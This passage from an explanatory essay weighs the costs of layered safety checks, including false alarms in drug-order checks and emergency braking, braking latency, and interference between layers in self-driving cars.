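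A clinic could adopt the same practice without the standard by tracking how old the eGFR result is each time the kidney check passes an order, and how often a new test contradicts the result on file. A rise in either figure would be a sign that the check was applying its rule to bad data.

### What the layers cost

False alarms are hard to avoid when danger is rare. Suppose one braking decision in 10,000 involves a real emergency, and a guard detects every emergency but also brakes in one out of 1,000 harmless situations. It will brake unnecessarily about ten times for every real emergency. Drivers or operators may then switch it off or delay it, as Uber did.

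Each new layer also adds false alarms. If six checks each independently reject 5% of correct drug orders, only 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or 74%, of correct orders pass them all. Staff would have to review about a quarter of the correct orders and would have less time for the incorrect ones.

Some layers also take time. If a guard takes half a second to determine whether to brake, a car at 20 metres per second travels another 10 metres. If that check starts 25 metres from the cliff on a dry road, the car has 15 metres left for braking and goes over at nearly 13 metres per second. Half a second wouldn't matter in a clinic, but Ramnauth and colleagues note that heavy layering can frustrate users of conversational systems. They add that most guardrail software checks one input or output at a time, so it can miss a conversation that becomes harmful through individually acceptable replies.

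Layers can also interfere with each other. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a car's main system may have to avoid a manoeuvre it has correctly judged to be safe, because the manoeuvre would set off the emergency brakes. They also suggest that a layer with common-sense rules could correct a perception system that reports a bicycle on a freeway, since bicycles are not allowed there and the object may be a picture on the back of a truck. That correction would usually be right, but people do occasionally cycle onto freeways, and the rule would then delete a real person from the local model. A safer rule would lower the car's confidence in the bicycle without letting the car drive as if nothing were there.

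Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should design all the layers together, to prevent needless interventions while preserving the differences that make a second layer useful. Those aims conflict. If teams share a definition of what counts as an obstacle, their layers will rarely interfere with each other, but every layer will miss whatever that definition leaves out.
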